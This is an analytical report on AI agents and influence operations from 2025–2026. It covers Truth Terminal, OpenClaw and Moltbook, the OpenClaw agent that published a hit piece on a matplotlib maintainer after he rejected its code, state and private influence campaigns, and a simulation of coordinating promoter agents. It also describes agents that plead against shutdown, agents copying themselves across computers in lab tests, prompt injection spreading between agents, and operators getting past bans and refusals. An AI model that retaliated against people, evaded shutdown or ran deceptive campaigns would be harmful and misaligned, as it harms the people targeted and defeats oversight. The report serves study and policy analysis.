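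The bot's holdings, mostly coins that fans had sent, passed $66 million in early 2025. That year Ayrey set up the Truth Collective, a planned non-profit that would own the wallets and the bot's intellectual property until the law allows an AI to own things. He also runs Upward Spiral, a research group trying to shape the behaviour of future models by producing more hopeful training text.

Truth Terminal had nearly 250,000 followers by October 2025 and was still running in 2026. Solana Compass reports that the operation has changed little, with one person approving the posts, no official coin, and an unfinished legal arrangement. The wallet is worth far less than at its peak. Requests for money from AI agents seemed novel when Andreessen answered one, but had become a nuisance by September 2026. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents that ask strangers for $20 and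 warn that they will be shut down without it, sometimes while posing as children.

### Who could have stopped it

Anthropic had the earliest opportunity to intervene. It could have closed Ayrey's account while he was recording the conversations, and his attempts to talk Claude past its limits might have given the company grounds. But it would have had to act months before the bot or the coin existed, on the evidence of some eccentric discussions about philosophy and obscene memes. Once Ayrey had saved the transcripts, closing his account would not have stopped him from training another company's model on them.

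Meta had no comparable power over the Llama weights. The Llama 3.1 model card, which is copied on Hugging Face, allows developers to fine-tune the model but prohibits illegal uses and uses that violate Meta's policies. Meta could have tried to enforce those terms in court, but crude jokes and support for a memecoin probably would not have broken them. Coinlive's *Truth Terminal* mentions that Andreessen sat on Meta's board, which may have made the company less eager to try. If Ayrey was renting servers from Amazon, Amazon could have shut the bot down, but he could have moved the files elsewhere.

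X could have suspended the account at any time. The bot was easy to identify because it posted under one name, said it was an AI and had a publicly known owner. Suspending it before 10 October would probably have prevented the GOAT boom, since the audience was on X and the coin's creator found the joke there. A suspension in November would have been too late to stop people trading the coin on other sites.

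Ayrey had the most control. He could refuse any post, and unlike Kilcher he did not offer his modified model for download, so he could also have retired the bot without other people having copies. Refusing to endorse GOAT would have denied the coin its best advertisement, but might not have stopped it from spreading, because it was already on sale and its buyers could keep promoting it without his permission.

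## OpenClaw and Moltbook, 2026: agents run at home on hosted models

Truth Terminal could post only when Andy Ayrey let it. In early 2026 thousands of hobbyists installed OpenClaw, open-source software that lets an agent send messages, browse the web and publish text without prior approval. They ran the software on their own machines, but it usually called a model hosted by a company, which could still cut the agent off. In February one of these agents published an attack on a volunteer programmer and kept running for another six days.

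### The parts of OpenClaw

OpenClaw's main program, the Gateway, runs all day on a laptop, a home server or a rented machine. It links a model to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord, so the owner can send the agent a task from a phone and read the result in the same chat.

The agent's character and memory are text files on that machine. SOUL.md describes how the agent should behave, and other files hold facts about the owner, long-term notes and a daily diary. The model does not learn between sessions, so the software supplies the files again each time, and the agent adds to them as it works. Kilcher and Ayrey each fine-tuned a model to give it a personality, but an OpenClaw owner only has to write a paragraph of English.

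A timer makes the agent act even when nobody has written to it. By default it starts a turn every 30 minutes, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, according to OpenClaw's documentation. On each turn the agent can check its notes and act. Owners can change the interval and schedule other jobs for set times. The agent can run commands, manage files, fill in web forms and start other agents to work in parallel. Owners can also add "skills", packages of task instructions that people share on a public site.

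The owner chooses the model. The options in OpenClaw's documentation include Anthropic, OpenAI, MiniMax and OpenRouter, as well as models on the owner's own hardware. An owner can give different jobs to different models and name a backup in case of an outage. The backup also makes revoking an account less effective, because an agent cut off by one provider can continue with the next.

OpenClaw's developers say it can draft advertising copy and sales messages. They advise owners to avoid spam, follow local laws and platform policies, and approve each message before it goes out, a step Ayrey kept. But an owner can ignore this advice and tell the agent to stop asking for approval.

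### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where only AI agents were supposed to write. Agents posted, commented and voted, much as people do on Reddit. Within days the site advertised 1.5 million agents. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

Moltbook had far fewer human owners than agents. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found on 31 January that a missing security setting let anyone read and change the site's database. The founder had said that AI wrote all of the site's code. The records listed about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. Nothing limited how many agents a person could register. Fortune (2026) reports that Gal Nagli, one of the researchers, said he had directed his own agent to register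 a million users. If the site's total included that million, the other owners averaged about 30 agents each.

Moltbook also had no way to check that an "agent" was a machine, and a person could post as one with a simple web request. 404 Media saw "a huge amount of clearly human activity" passing for interesting AI behaviour.

The ownership figures don't show whether the agents were autonomous, though an earlier article in Fortune (2026) concluded from Wiz's findings that the vast majority were not. Someone with 88 agents could have left them all to run alone or written every post by hand. The figures do show how easily a few people can look like a crowd on a site without registration limits, which would be useful for someone promoting a product to know.

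Wiz and the site's maintainer closed the security holes in a little over three hours. Until then, anyone who found them could take over any agent's account or rewrite any post, so early Moltbook posts are poor evidence of what agents do on their own.

### How one agent's post can instruct another

A model receives a single stretch of text containing the owner's goal, the agent's notes and whatever the agent has just read. Developers train models to follow the owner and treat the rest as information, but the training is not reliable. An agent that reads a post containing a command may carry out that command. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

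Such a command can spread like a chain letter on a forum full of agents. The agents check the forum on a timer and may not consider who wrote a post. Suppose a post contains an instruction for every reader to vote for it and repeat its text. An agent that obeys publishes a new copy, which exposes other agents to the same instruction. An agent may also save the command in its memory files, where it would remain after a moderator deleted the original post.

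The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites an assessment that flagged 506 prompt injection attacks in the site's first 72 hours. Some could have led agents to vote for posts or follow accounts. These were attempts, so we can't infer from the count how many agents obeyed or passed the text on. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that people tried to command other people's agents, but much weaker evidence that the commands spread from agent to agent. The open database also made a simpler attack possible, in which someone could insert a command into a post that thousands of agents were already reading.

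Promoters also need votes and follows. A promoter who can get them from other people's agents needs no agents of their own, and the owners pay for the computing without knowing what their agents are promoting. A company that hosts the model has a good chance of noticing, since the same odd instruction would appear in many customers' prompts at once. It could then filter out the text for all of them. If the models ran on thousands of private machines, only the forum would be able to see the pattern.

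Models run at home may also be easier to command. OpenClaw's guide *Local Models* warns that small or heavily compressed models raise the risk of prompt injection.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a minor speed improvement to the project on GitHub. Shambaugh turned it down because the project requires a human to be involved in new code, and because he had written up the task so that a beginner could learn from it.

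The agent replied with a link to its blog, where it had published about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. "Judge the code, not the coder," it added in the discussion. Willison (2026) considered this significantly worse than an incident two months earlier, when agents in a project called AI Village had spammed well-known programmers with "acts of kindness". MJ Rathbun had attacked a person's reputation to get its code accepted. It later posted an apology but left the attack online.

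The attack persuaded some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. This is a rough estimate by the target of the attack, but it is plausible because few readers would check the full discussion on GitHub. Press coverage made things worse. 404 Media reports that Ars Technica withdrew an article about the case because it contained fabricated quotes, and admitted they had come from an AI.

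### What the operator asked for

The operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had also told it to set its own reminders, check for mentions of its name, respond to comments and blog frequently about its work. When the agent told the operator about a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

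By this account, nobody asked the agent to research Shambaugh or write about him, and the operator did not read the post before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it only to "act more professional". One clause in the statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", contradicts the rest, most likely because a "not" is missing.

The agent's SOUL.md file falls somewhere between an instruction and a free choice. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, to support free speech, and "Don't be an asshole". It contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's refusals. The operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added or changed. Shambaugh points out that OpenClaw's default version of the file invites the agent to rewrite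 it, so the agent may have written part of the description of its own character.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent throughout. He based the last figure partly on an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

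His strongest evidence is the timing. Shambaugh reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. The agent had also researched and written its long posts faster than a person could. Software was therefore very likely doing the work, but the timing is weaker evidence of who picked the target, because an operator could have sent one short message during those 59 hours and left the rest to the agent. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that prompting one to do it would be trivial. No public logs show what the operator typed, so the 75% figure depends a good deal on the word of an anonymous operator who had reason to play down their part.

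Even if the account is true, the operator not only failed to watch the agent but also gave it a blog and told it to publish often and to answer critics without checking first. If the operator had needed to approve every post, as with Truth Terminal, they would at least have had to read this one before it was published.

### Why no provider stopped it

The operator switched between several models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. One company's model presumably wrote the attack, with Shambaugh's name in the prompt, and could have refused. He says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites. But an agent defending its work against a named critic may look much like a person writing an angry opinion column. A provider that handled only one step could easily have missed the retaliation, which was clearer from the whole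 sequence: the agent had its code rejected, looked into the person who rejected it, published an article about him and posted the link where his colleagues would see it.

The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and, as Shambaugh notes, never explained why. During that time the case was widely discussed online and in the press. A model provider could have closed the operator's account if it had connected the story to a customer, but the public knew only a GitHub username, and the providers may not have known which of them was serving the agent. GitHub could have suspended the agent's account. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete it, so that a record would remain, and asked the operator to shut the agent down. The GitHub account then became inactive.

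Providers can restrict many agents at once far more easily than they can trace a particular one. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that on 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans with OpenClaw. They could still run their agents by paying for usage, which could cost up to 50 times as much per month. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined OpenAI in February, called the change a betrayal of open-source developers. Anthropic made the change because the agents were expensive to run, and nothing suggests that it was trying to prevent misuse. But the change affected thousands of users at once, and a provider could do the same for safety reasons.

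### Edwards's forecast, ten months later

The journalist Benj Edwards wrote in Ars Technica in February 2026 that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could still cut off troublesome agents because the agents depended on their models. Edwards predicted that within a year or two, models that people could run at home would be good enough to replace the hosted ones, and no provider would be able to cut the agents off.

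OpenClaw's users have moved away from those companies, at least on OpenRouter. For the month to early December 2026, OpenRouter's page for OpenClaw ranks Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese company StepFun, first with about 3 trillion tokens. Four versions of DeepSeek's Flash model processed 2.9 trillion between them. The only model in the top ten from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in tenth place with 125 billion, about 1.5% of the top ten's total. The other nine came from companies that publish the weights of many of their models, though not necessarily of every model listed.

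This ranking probably exaggerates the change. According to OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw*, it counts only tokens that pass through OpenRouter, so it leaves out owners who pay Anthropic or OpenAI directly. It also favours cheap models, since people can afford to leave those running all day.

The agents in the ranking also run on hosted models. Their requests go through OpenRouter to a company's servers, and that company can still refuse to serve them. So for these owners, the power to cut off an agent has weakened and spread from a few developers to many hosting companies, which is not the outcome Edwards predicted.

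His prediction about the models looks better. If models that run on gaming cards are still six to twelve months behind the best, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, a home model in December 2026 is about as good as the best hosted models were when Edwards was writing. NVIDIA, which sells the cards, already gives instructions in *Install a local-first AI agent* for running OpenClaw on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 models, including a 27-billion-parameter one for cards with 24 gigabytes of memory. But OpenClaw's own guide described a single 24-gigabyte card as suitable only for lighter prompts and recommended hardware worth about $30,000 or more.

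Memory is the main difficulty. An OpenClaw agent's prompt has to hold its character, notes, tools and recent messages as well as the task. NVIDIA recommends room for at least 64,000 tokens where the hardware allows it. Tom's Hardware got half that from one standard program on a top gaming card. That limit would mainly hamper agents like MJ Rathbun, which read other people's code all day.

Edwards's estimate of one or two years is therefore reasonable for a general assistant but too long for an agent that only has to promote something. A small model could already do that job in February 2026, and some influence campaigns were already running on downloaded models. Most OpenClaw owners probably stayed on hosted models for convenience and quality, but those reasons would not stop an operator who expected a ban from using a downloaded model.

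An agent whose model runs on its owner's computer stops when the owner switches that computer off. In laboratory experiments in 2026, agents on open-weight models avoided this limit by copying themselves, including their weights, from one computer to another. The researchers had built the test networks with weaknesses for the agents to find and nobody defending them. Computers on the internet are more varied, many have the latest security fixes, and some have staff watching for intruders. A copied agent would also need a computer with enough memory to run its model, and the owner of an expensive graphics card may well notice it running at full load.

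## Influence campaigns run on downloaded models, 2025 and 2026

Influence operations are coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. The people who run them, unlike most OpenClaw owners, have reason to fear losing access to their model, because OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers look for such operators and close their accounts. In 2025 and 2026, some operators were using models they had downloaded. Outsiders can't watch what happens on a private machine, so the evidence is patchy. The best-documented case came to light because someone whose colleagues reportedly had local models repeatedly used ChatGPT for paperwork.

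### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister later that month. She had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement.

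The user already had a six-part plan. Operators would post hostile comments about Takaichi, accuse her of far-right leanings, and stir up anger about the cost of living and American tariffs. They would also complain to Japanese politicians about her views on immigration, using fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. The last part was to spread favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped asking.

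About two weeks later the user returned and asked for help polishing a status report. The report described a campaign that had already begun, covering every part of the plan except the one about Inner Mongolia, and included a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag from late October on X, on the blogging site Blogspot and on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, next to memes about Takaichi. In November, accounts posting the same memes switched to a version of the hashtag in more natural Japanese. None of the material appeared to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv user had labelled four of five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators probably had another image model.

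The same user edited reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to one report, the programme had 300 staff in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user described teams using AI models, mostly on their own machines, to monitor social media, profile people, translate and write posts. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with two Chinese open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in pictures. OpenAI could not confirm this and does not identify which model, if any, wrote the posts about Takaichi.

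### What the refusal achieved

ChatGPT's refusal delayed the campaign by two weeks at most, and possibly not at all. The user had already written the plan, and a large staff could carry it out without ChatGPT's advice. The campaign did drop the Inner Mongolia part, but that may have been for another reason, such as that praise for a Chinese region would have made it easier to guess who was behind the attacks.

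OpenAI's monitoring achieved more. The user came back to a hosted model for editing, which allowed the company to learn the hashtag, trace it across several websites, close the account and publish its findings. OpenAI also connected the campaign to older ones. An X account that posted the hashtag in November had spent several days in January insulting a well-known Chinese dissident and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. If the user had asked a local copy of Qwen to polish the report, outsiders would have seen some obscure memes and known much less about where they came from. Taking such reports to an American company was an odd mistake, and other operators may not repeat it.

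Providers can also share what they learn. *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) describes a Russian operation that promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. It shared information with Meta, which then removed 24 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages, according to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Meta can find such networks without a provider's help, because it detects most of them from the accounts' behaviour, but when an operator runs the model privately, no provider has information to share.

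### Where blocked operators go

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in September 2026 that the company had seen some of the people it blocks switch to open models when its safeguards or bans caused too much friction. His remark, which includes no figures, appears in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, an article about state surveillance, so it is only indirect evidence about influence campaigns.

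The article's example is from Mali, where a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that the finished system runs on the customer's premises with local models. Banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the software but left the system running. The ban may not have led to the choice of a local model, since an intelligence service would probably want to keep intercepted calls on its own machines anyway.

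The security company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian-linked network of fake news websites, was using its own copies of Meta's Llama 3 models instead of a Western provider's service. These were "uncensored" versions, like the altered models on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether a ban prompted the choice.

Other operators stayed on hosted models and worked around bans and refusals. Anthropic found a person working alone in rural Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news in fixed batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. Claude refused several requests from a Turkish company that was building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia, and each time the company negotiated milder wording. Anthropic found a campaign in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about banned users who had returned to OpenAI's service. All of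 these operators could have downloaded a model, but they presumably found it easier to open another account or rephrase the request, which suggests that they found the bans tolerable.

An operator's location also affects which model they choose. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, and the people using three accounts for Iranian propaganda institutions had to use foreign phone numbers and disguise their location. An Iranian operator might therefore download a model without ever having had a request refused. Chinese police can use DeepSeek and Qwen, which are domestic products, without sending sensitive files to an American company. The police would probably use these models even if ChatGPT never refused their requests.

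An operator's use of a local model does not show that another model's safeguards drove them to it. No one knows how common local models are in influence operations. All nine operations in Anthropic's report used Claude, but Anthropic was looking for misuse of Claude, so the report cannot show how often operators use local models.

### The agent campaigns reported in September 2026

People apparently still did much of the work in the Takaichi campaign, but on 18 September 2026 The New York Times reported campaigns in which agents did nearly all of it. ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) reproduces much of the story. According to US officials and security researchers, groups in Iran, China and Israel had built agents on Chinese open-weight models and deployed hundreds of them on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok. The agents created networks of fake accounts, filled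 them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated what the accounts said.

In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating fake accounts or manipulating a discussion. The officials did not explain how. They considered the campaigns crude, but thought this was one of the first times that agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

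Investigators traced the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to those countries' governments and the Israeli ones to two private companies. They gave some detail about Iran and one of the companies but almost none about China, so readers cannot tell whether the Chinese campaign was connected to the police teams that OpenAI described.

The officials spoke anonymously and published no technical evidence, but one of the Israeli companies has confirmed on the record that it gave agents control of about a thousand accounts. This establishes that agents have posted on real social networks at this scale, though not that they did every part of the job.

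### IntelEye's 10,000 accounts

IntelEye is a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of NSO Group, a spyware maker that the United States has blacklisted. A US security official said IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts, which replied to posts about Israel's coming national election. Some of the accounts' posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

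The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* reports that Maor Sellek, a co-founder of IntelEye, gave a smaller number and a different purpose. He said IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts for agents that used a DeepSeek model, but only about 1,000 of the accounts were operational. He said the agents commented on posts to boost engagement and were not very successful. Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and called the work defensive research. The Indian Express reports that he described it as an experiment to test the safety of AI models.

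The officials said that agents had opened the fake accounts, but in the only campaign whose operator has spoken publicly, people bought them. Agents may have opened accounts in the other campaigns. But IntelEye had capable agents and technical staff and still chose to buy accounts, which suggests that opening them was still difficult to automate. Nine in ten of the purchased accounts were of no use. Sellek did not explain why, but they may have been faulty when IntelEye bought them, or the platforms may have suspended them.

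It is also uncertain whether IntelEye ran a downloaded copy of the model. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells access to the models on its own servers. Sellek said the company wanted to learn how people could misuse "models with insufficient safeguards", so the agents may have used the model unmodified.

The research explanation is plausible but hard to check. A client with a stake in the election would not normally pay for posts on both sides, but a tester might not care which side the posts supported, and neither might a company that wanted to show its technology to future clients. ynet's *"צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report, includes Sellek's claim that the model itself chose the topics and wrote the texts. Sellek conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms about the experiment. A Meta spokesman described it as an apparent coordinated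 attempt to create inauthentic accounts on several platforms, and said Meta's automated systems had removed most of the accounts.

Whatever the company's motive, the Israelis who read or answered the comments before an election were part of an experiment that nobody had told them about, like the users of /pol/ in 2022. IntelEye could have learned a good deal from a simulated network with no real voters.

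### Did Meta find the same Iranian network?

The Iranian campaign worried the officials most. They said agents ran fake accounts that posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and anti-Republican views. Nearly 80,000 people followed these accounts, which were active in the first half of 2026.

Meta had described an Iranian network a month earlier. The company removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme accounts and tagged real journalists and politicians in the hope of working with them. They routed all their internet traffic through servers in the United States and Canada, which hid its Iranian origin.

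These are almost certainly the same network, because the dates, targets, disguises and follower counts all match. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* also identifies the Iranian campaign as one that Axios had covered, and Axios had covered Meta's 35 accounts. Another Iranian network in Meta's report had a similar following of 77,200 Instagram accounts, but it posed as local news outlets for readers in Azerbaijan.

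Accounts differ on what the AI did. Meta found that the operators had used AI to make some of the content, but does not mention agents in this case. It also wrote that it had not yet seen hostile groups use agents "extensively at scale". Axios, in *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, described the tactics as "not especially novel", with only the size of the audience standing out. The New York Times, by contrast, counted the campaign among the first of its kind.

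Both could be right, because Meta sees how accounts behave on its own services, while intelligence agencies may have learned from other sources how the Iranians produced the posts. Meta's wording also doesn't rule out small trials, and 35 accounts is a small number. But "hundreds" of agents seems like too many for 35 accounts. The other agents may have worked on X or TikTok, although Meta doesn't mention other platforms for this network, as it does for several others. The officials may also have been describing all the campaigns together, in which case most of the agents could have been Chinese or Israeli.

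The network doesn't look much like a swarm of agents either. Its 31 Instagram accounts averaged at least 2,500 followers, which suggests that somebody had built up a few convincing characters. A handful of people with an image generator could do that, although agents could too.

The network's size and Iranian origin are therefore well supported. The claim that agents running on a Chinese model operated it rests on unnamed officials, some of whom were worried about the approaching midterm elections. Meta publishes open-weight models and has little reason to emphasise their misuse. Unless someone releases technical evidence, the safest conclusion is that the Iranian campaign used AI and may have used agents.

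### The Israeli operation that used an API

Meta's report describes a clearer case of automation, an operation in Israel with 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and four Facebook pages. Meta assessed that it sold its services to several clients. The operation posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Britain, Togo and Angola. Before the 2026 French municipal elections, it created brands that attacked candidates and spread stories about the "Islamization" of France.

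The operators called their method "Mother-Child". The main accounts published the political content, and clusters of automated accounts commented on it to make it look popular and help it reach more people. The operators connected their software to the API of an AI platform to write comments that suited each post.

The Times of Israel takes this to be the second Israeli campaign reported by The New York Times, the one whose operator nobody has named. ynet instead mentions Meta's description in connection with IntelEye, perhaps because Meta's figure of 1,044 is close to the thousand accounts that Sellek described. The Times of Israel is probably right, because IntelEye's agents were commenting on an Israeli election, but Meta does not list Israel among the countries that the operation targeted.

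An API normally connects to a hosted model, so this operation did not need to download one. Meta does not name the platform. It could have been a company that hosts Chinese open-weight models, which would fit The New York Times's account, or the provider of a closed model. Either way, the company could have cut off the operation's access, but there is no sign that it noticed the misuse.

The operations on Claude also show that an operator can run a large campaign without a downloaded model. One French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, with more than 250 X accounts to comment on them. Anthropic then banned the agency. A downloaded model probably would not have written better articles, but the agency could have kept using it after the ban.

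### How many people saw the posts

Very few people saw the posts about Takaichi. By late November 2025 the most popular version of the campaign's YouTube video had four views. Most of the posts on X had no likes, replies or shares, and the most viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably missed some of the material, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in its first few days.

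The wider Chinese programme did little better, by the user's own figures. The user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. People seldom understate their results when reporting on their own work, so the true figure is unlikely to be much higher.

The Iranian accounts reached far more people. Meta estimated their reach as "moderate", and a spokesperson told Axios that engagement was "meaningful but limited", which is more than most state-backed campaigns achieve. The Israeli operation that used the API had about 248,000 Instagram followers, but some of them may have been the operators' own accounts, because they ran hundreds of fake ones to make their main accounts look popular.

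A case in OpenAI's report helps explain these differences. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six of them later appeared on different X accounts. One had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The comparison is imperfect because the texts differed, but the same model wrote them all at the same time. The obvious explanation is the size of each account's existing audience.

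Among the influence campaigns Anthropic reported, it found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material. The company rated most of the campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays in a single community on one platform, to six. A Kenyan campaign that produced tweets in batches of 50 scored one. An operation in the Central African Republic scored four because a Russian-backed radio station broadcast its material every day.

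Downloading a model lets an operator generate unlimited text, but it doesn't bring in readers. Truth Terminal had the same problem until its followers found a way to make money from the joke. Kyle Crichton, a Georgetown University researcher quoted by The Jerusalem Post, expects campaigns led by agents to become more common, partly because agents can blend in and look more like human users. The shortage of readers will matter less if agents learn to build followings over months, as the Iranian operators somehow did. IntelEye's agents had not managed this, even with a thousand working accounts and an election to discuss.

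### What effect the campaigns had

Nobody has measured whether any of these campaigns changed a reader's opinion or vote. The follower counts are weak evidence of influence, since someone may follow a meme account because it is funny and ignore its politics. The Iranian operators also sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets to propose working together, but a Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of these approaches succeeded.

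The Chinese programme may have had more effect on its targets than on the public. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up after the teams harassed them. One tactic was to provoke the critic Hui Bo into arguments on X and then file thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI could not confirm who had sent any complaints, but in late November 2025 X was restricting Hui's account, and a search for Hui's name brought up impostors instead. The operators also spread a false obituary of the activist Jie Lijian, with photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America reported on those posts in 2023.

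Low view counts do not prove that such a campaign is harmless. A complaint can work even if only a moderator sees it, and a fake obituary can hurt its subject even if few other people see it. The counts do not show that the campaign worked either, and several of the dissidents the user named were still posting at the end of November.

No one can confidently attribute any of this harm to downloaded models. The obituary appeared in August 2023, well before DeepSeek-R1 existed, and people could have made it with ordinary software. A team of 300 can follow and provoke only so many people at once. Local models might let the same team harass more people by reading their posts and drafting the replies.

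## Experiments with agents told only what to promote

Outsiders rarely learn what instructions the operator of a real campaign gave its models, but researchers who build their own campaign can choose the instructions and keep every post. In three projects from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave language models, nearly all of them downloadable, a political position to promote and recorded what the models did. No real reader saw the posts, so these projects are much better evidence of what agents can do than of how people respond.

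### Ten promoters among fifty accounts

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) from the University of Southern California, the University of Naples and Northwestern University built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They told ten of the agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that the others didn't know at the start. The other 40 represented ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts active during the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's position and half opposed it.

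Each run lasted 50 rounds. In each round, the software showed every agent up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half chosen at random from other accounts. The agent could then post, reply, re-share, follow someone or do nothing, and no person chose its actions. It also had a record of its earlier actions and the responses to its posts.

The team compared three versions of the promoters' instructions. The simplest gave each promoter the goal but did not identify the others working towards it. The second added the names of the other nine promoters. In the third, the promoters also met in a private channel every five rounds, where they reviewed how their posts had done and proposed three ideas each. A separate agent counted the proposals and sent back the five most popular as the plan.

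| Average result | Goal only | Names of teammates | Regular planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of promoters' re-shares that went to other promoters | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Share of possible links between promoters that formed | 75% | 90% | 87% |
| Similarity of promoters' posts (1 is the maximum) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Original posts that contained the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per promoter post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
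| Posts in the average chain that a promoter started | 3.74 | 4.22 | 4.37 |

Promoters who were told only their goal, with no list of teammates, still gave 83% of their re-shares to one another. They probably didn't need to recognise a teammate, because any agent looking for posts that praised the candidate would mostly find posts by the other promoters. An operator could therefore get something that looks like teamwork by giving ten copies of a model the same single instruction.

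The effect on ordinary users was smaller. Promoters made up about 20% of the accounts that an ordinary user could re-share. They received 25% of ordinary users' re-shares in the goal-only version and 32% with regular planning. Replies from ordinary users stayed at about one for every three promoter posts. The average chain grew by 17% from the simplest version to the most elaborate, but that count includes the promoters' re-shares of each other.

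The rise in hashtag use may be due to chance, because the goal-only figure varied widely between runs. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) also reported the same hashtag figures in an earlier preprint of the same title, when they had done three runs of each version instead of ten, so the published figures may not include the later runs. In the preprint, more than 80% of the sympathetic users had adopted the hashtag after seeing only ten promoter posts that contained it, while opponents needed many more. A user may also include a hashtag in a post that argues against it.

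The team then repeated the experiment with 500 agents, 100 of them promoters, over 300 rounds. Promoters again coordinated more closely when they knew who their teammates were, and their posts started longer chains. But promoters still made up a fifth of the population, far more than in a real campaign, and the imitation network had no moderators to suspend them.

### What the instructions contained

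The university's announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), presents the "names of teammates" result as the most striking. According to the announcement, just telling agents who their teammates are makes them coordinate almost as well as regular planning does. Orlando and colleagues also write that none of the agents received explicit guidelines for coordinating.

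Besides listing names, however, the prompt in the paper's appendix told the promoters that they must actively coordinate with the others, that coordination was "not optional" and that they should always consider how to support their teammates' work. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the names from the effect of being ordered to coordinate. The goal-only version mostly avoids this problem, although its prompt also mentioned "an orchestrated influence campaign", which implies that others are involved.

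Every promoter's instructions began by calling it a state-sponsored operator, which made the deception explicit. Llama still performed the role instead of refusing, and the team describes no step to remove its safeguards. The model may have treated the task as fiction, since the setting was invented. But a real operator could describe a real campaign in the same words, and the model would have no reliable way to tell the difference.

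Luca Luceri, who led the USC side of the work, told Ballon that fully automated coordination is "already technically possible", but stressed that the study was only a simulation. He is right about the writing and re-sharing, but the simulation gave each agent a working account and an audience, which the operators of real campaigns found hardest to get.

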